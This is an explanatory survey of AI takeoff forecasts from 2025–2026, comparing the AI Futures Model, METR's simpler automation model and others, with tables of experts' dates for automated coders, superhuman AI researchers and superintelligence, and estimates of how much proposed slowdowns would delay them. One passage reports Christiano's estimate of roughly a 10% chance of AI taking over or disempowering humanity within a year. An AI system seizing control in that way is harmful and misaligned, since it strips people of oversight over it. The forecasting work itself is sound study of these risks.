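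In the model's median case, taste doesn't improve fast enough after SAR to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of software research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, four doublings would take about 32 months in the median case and 15 months at a ratio of 0.7. AI can still reach superintelligence when better taste alone would not be enough, because the supply of chips also keeps growing.

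With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The model left out chip production and the wider economy. It also did not allow for companies with vast amounts of AI labour switching to kinds of research that need less compute, which Lifland thought they could do.

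The results depend heavily on how the forecasters build the model. Their previous model, from April 2025, had predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an AC, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. AI Futures attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
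| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Including compute for experiments | about 1 year later |

Part of the two years came from fixing a bug and accounting for diminishing returns, which the old model had mistakenly left out. The group acknowledges that these improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

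### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In its first update of the year, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, now thought an AC would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people one year, rather than three years as he had previously thought. This threshold is a judgement, and no test had shown which length was right.

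In August the group added two ways of setting the threshold that don't use time horizons. It prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so in the simplest version uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts an AC in May 2028.

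Small changes in these inputs shift the forecast. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, a figure the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the AC would arrive about six months earlier. Uplift in the surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, but the forecasters used the longer figure to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of the period.

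The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC.

Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

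The forecasters still disagreed with one another, mostly about how long an AC might take if it did not come soon. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

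The August version also added the time needed to train each new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasting model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, so Halstead capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August they had judged that AI was advancing about 70–90% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*, but their new estimate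 put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario.

All the forecasters now expect a SAR at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date a SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
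| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

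Most of these methods don't allow for further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so they may underestimate the pace of progress. But several depend on data from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's recent progress is unusual or METR has overestimated it, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

The last method can also leave the forecast resting on a small number of simulations that were originally extreme cases in the model. If fewer than 4% match the evidence, a run of 1,000 leaves fewer than 40. In the typical matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers, but METR found none of AI's designs for new evaluations useful. The forecast moves later when the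 forecasters also require the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error in the model's parameters and structure. Their preliminary analysis reached no firm conclusion, but one of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI close to the AC level. The data may also account for part of the error. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had increased by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have increased the pace by a factor of about 1.2, and the model's error would be much less serious.

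### Objections to the revision

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence doesn't support the forecast for TED-AI, because it measures progress towards automating AI research. People who think superintelligence is far off often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but think AI would then need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds about that later step, which the AI Futures Model treats as more of the same progress.

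Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so experiment compute has probably grown faster than usual. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, raising experiment compute to twice its normal level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

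Tadepalli also finds the reported gains in productivity implausible. An earlier calculation by Tadepalli assumed that AI sped up each researcher's work sevenfold. If that were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to giving up its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use its newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their staff or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

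Another objection concerns the benchmarks behind many forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast without overturning it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubled every four months, AI would reach a given horizon on real tasks about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations did. If that continued, the delay would grow too. The gap matters most for forecasts that use the time-horizon method and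 much less for those based on the actual pace of research.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, tests how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity is necessary. The author, Thomas Kwa, reduced its 33 parameters to 8, partly because a single parameter governing the growth of time horizons could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049. His model doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is

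speed of software progress = (L ÷ (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1 − β</sup>,

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI can do, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at 90% automation their labour counts ten times.

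The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the settings. Multiplying effective compute by the same factor a second time raises the share to 88%, and a third time to 95%.

If the factor is 12, going from 50% to 99% takes about 100,000 times as much effective compute. The model starts with compute growing 2.6 times a year and software improving 5 times a year. At the combined rate of 13 times a year, this would take about four and a half years. But in the model, AI could do only 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. The summary of results gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research, though a later passage gives mid-2032.

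Kwa conservatively assumes that AI never automates everything, that more work on some tasks can't make up for a lack of work on others, and that research taste is not a separate skill. Even so, in most simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

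The weakest assumption is the curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks. Its slope is an educated guess, and Kwa calls the curve one of the two main uncertainties, along with the measurement of algorithmic progress. He built the model and wrote it up in only about 15 hours, and he thinks it probably can't be tested on earlier data because AI automated so little research before 2025.

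METR's later findings would be hard to fit into this model. Even at 0.35, the highest value the model allows for α, AI's labour alone would double the speed of software progress only if the available labour rose about sevenfold, which means AI doing 86% of research tasks. At 0.25, it would have to do 94%. Either AI is already much closer to full automation than Kwa assumed, labour matters more than his model allows, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

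His model also stops before takeoff as AI Futures defines it. It predicts when AI will do nearly all AI research, but doesn't simulate the effects of superhuman research taste after that.

| Model | Milestones | Main drivers | Main bottlenecks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Compute, algorithms and reinvestment | Tasks AI can't do, and chips to run it | About 3 years |
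| GATE, 2025 | AGI | The same, with investment that responds to economic growth | Investment and the compute needed for AGI | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | AC to superintelligence | Coding, research taste and compute | Compute for experiments | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 (Lifland's settings) |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | SAR and TED-AI | The same, adjusted to METR's findings | Compute for experiments and time to train models | SAR likely in 2027, 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 (the forecasters' overall view) |
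| METR, February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research tasks | Compute, algorithms and automation | Tasks that people still do | Late 2032 |

Only the rows for Davidson and for AI Futures in December 2025 give the length of a takeoff. The others give dates, which can differ without conflicting. GATE's 2034 and METR's 2032 are compatible, for instance, because AI could do nearly all AI research by 2032 and everything else by 2034.

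### What people predicted in November 2026

METR's assessment also changed the views of people who don't maintain a model. Christiano had defended gradual progress for years, but he gave one of the most alarming forecasts in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

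Christiano separately put the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

His forecast doesn't contradict his earlier belief that takeoff would probably be slow, because that belief was about the growth of world output.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, and earlier in the year would have put it at least most of a decade away. It is closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence as AI Futures defines it, which is AI far better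 than the best experts.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, AI uses a fixed stock of chips so much more efficiently that it might make ten years of progress in six months. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

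These two forecasts are about different events. Someone could think an explosion in the next three years is unlikely and still expect AI to take over all work eventually, through more chips, more data and gradual improvement. Erdil also expects rapid progress in the meantime, and thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

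Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the discussion, puts the probability of the explosion at over 50% and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
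|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI far better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
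| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most clearly, because they give probabilities for the same event by the same date. They accept that the gap is not huge. Both think that a 20% chance would require a serious plan, and that an international treaty would be easier to reach if the United States stopped antagonising China.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

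Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Small differences between forecasts from before and after August may therefore reflect this change.

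A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives the probability only for that case. If someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. If a slowdown occurred and TED-AI did not arrive, that would not show that the 50% was wrong.

Some slowdowns would make little difference. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland's group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use any new discoveries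 when training starts.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to develop the next one, which would slow the feedback loop itself. Lifland estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would postpone a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. If Anthropic continued it throughout takeoff, the median delay would be about two weeks for a SAR and four weeks for TED-AI.

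Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than the waits, probably because each model helps build the next, so lost time accumulates over several generations. The delays are still short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.
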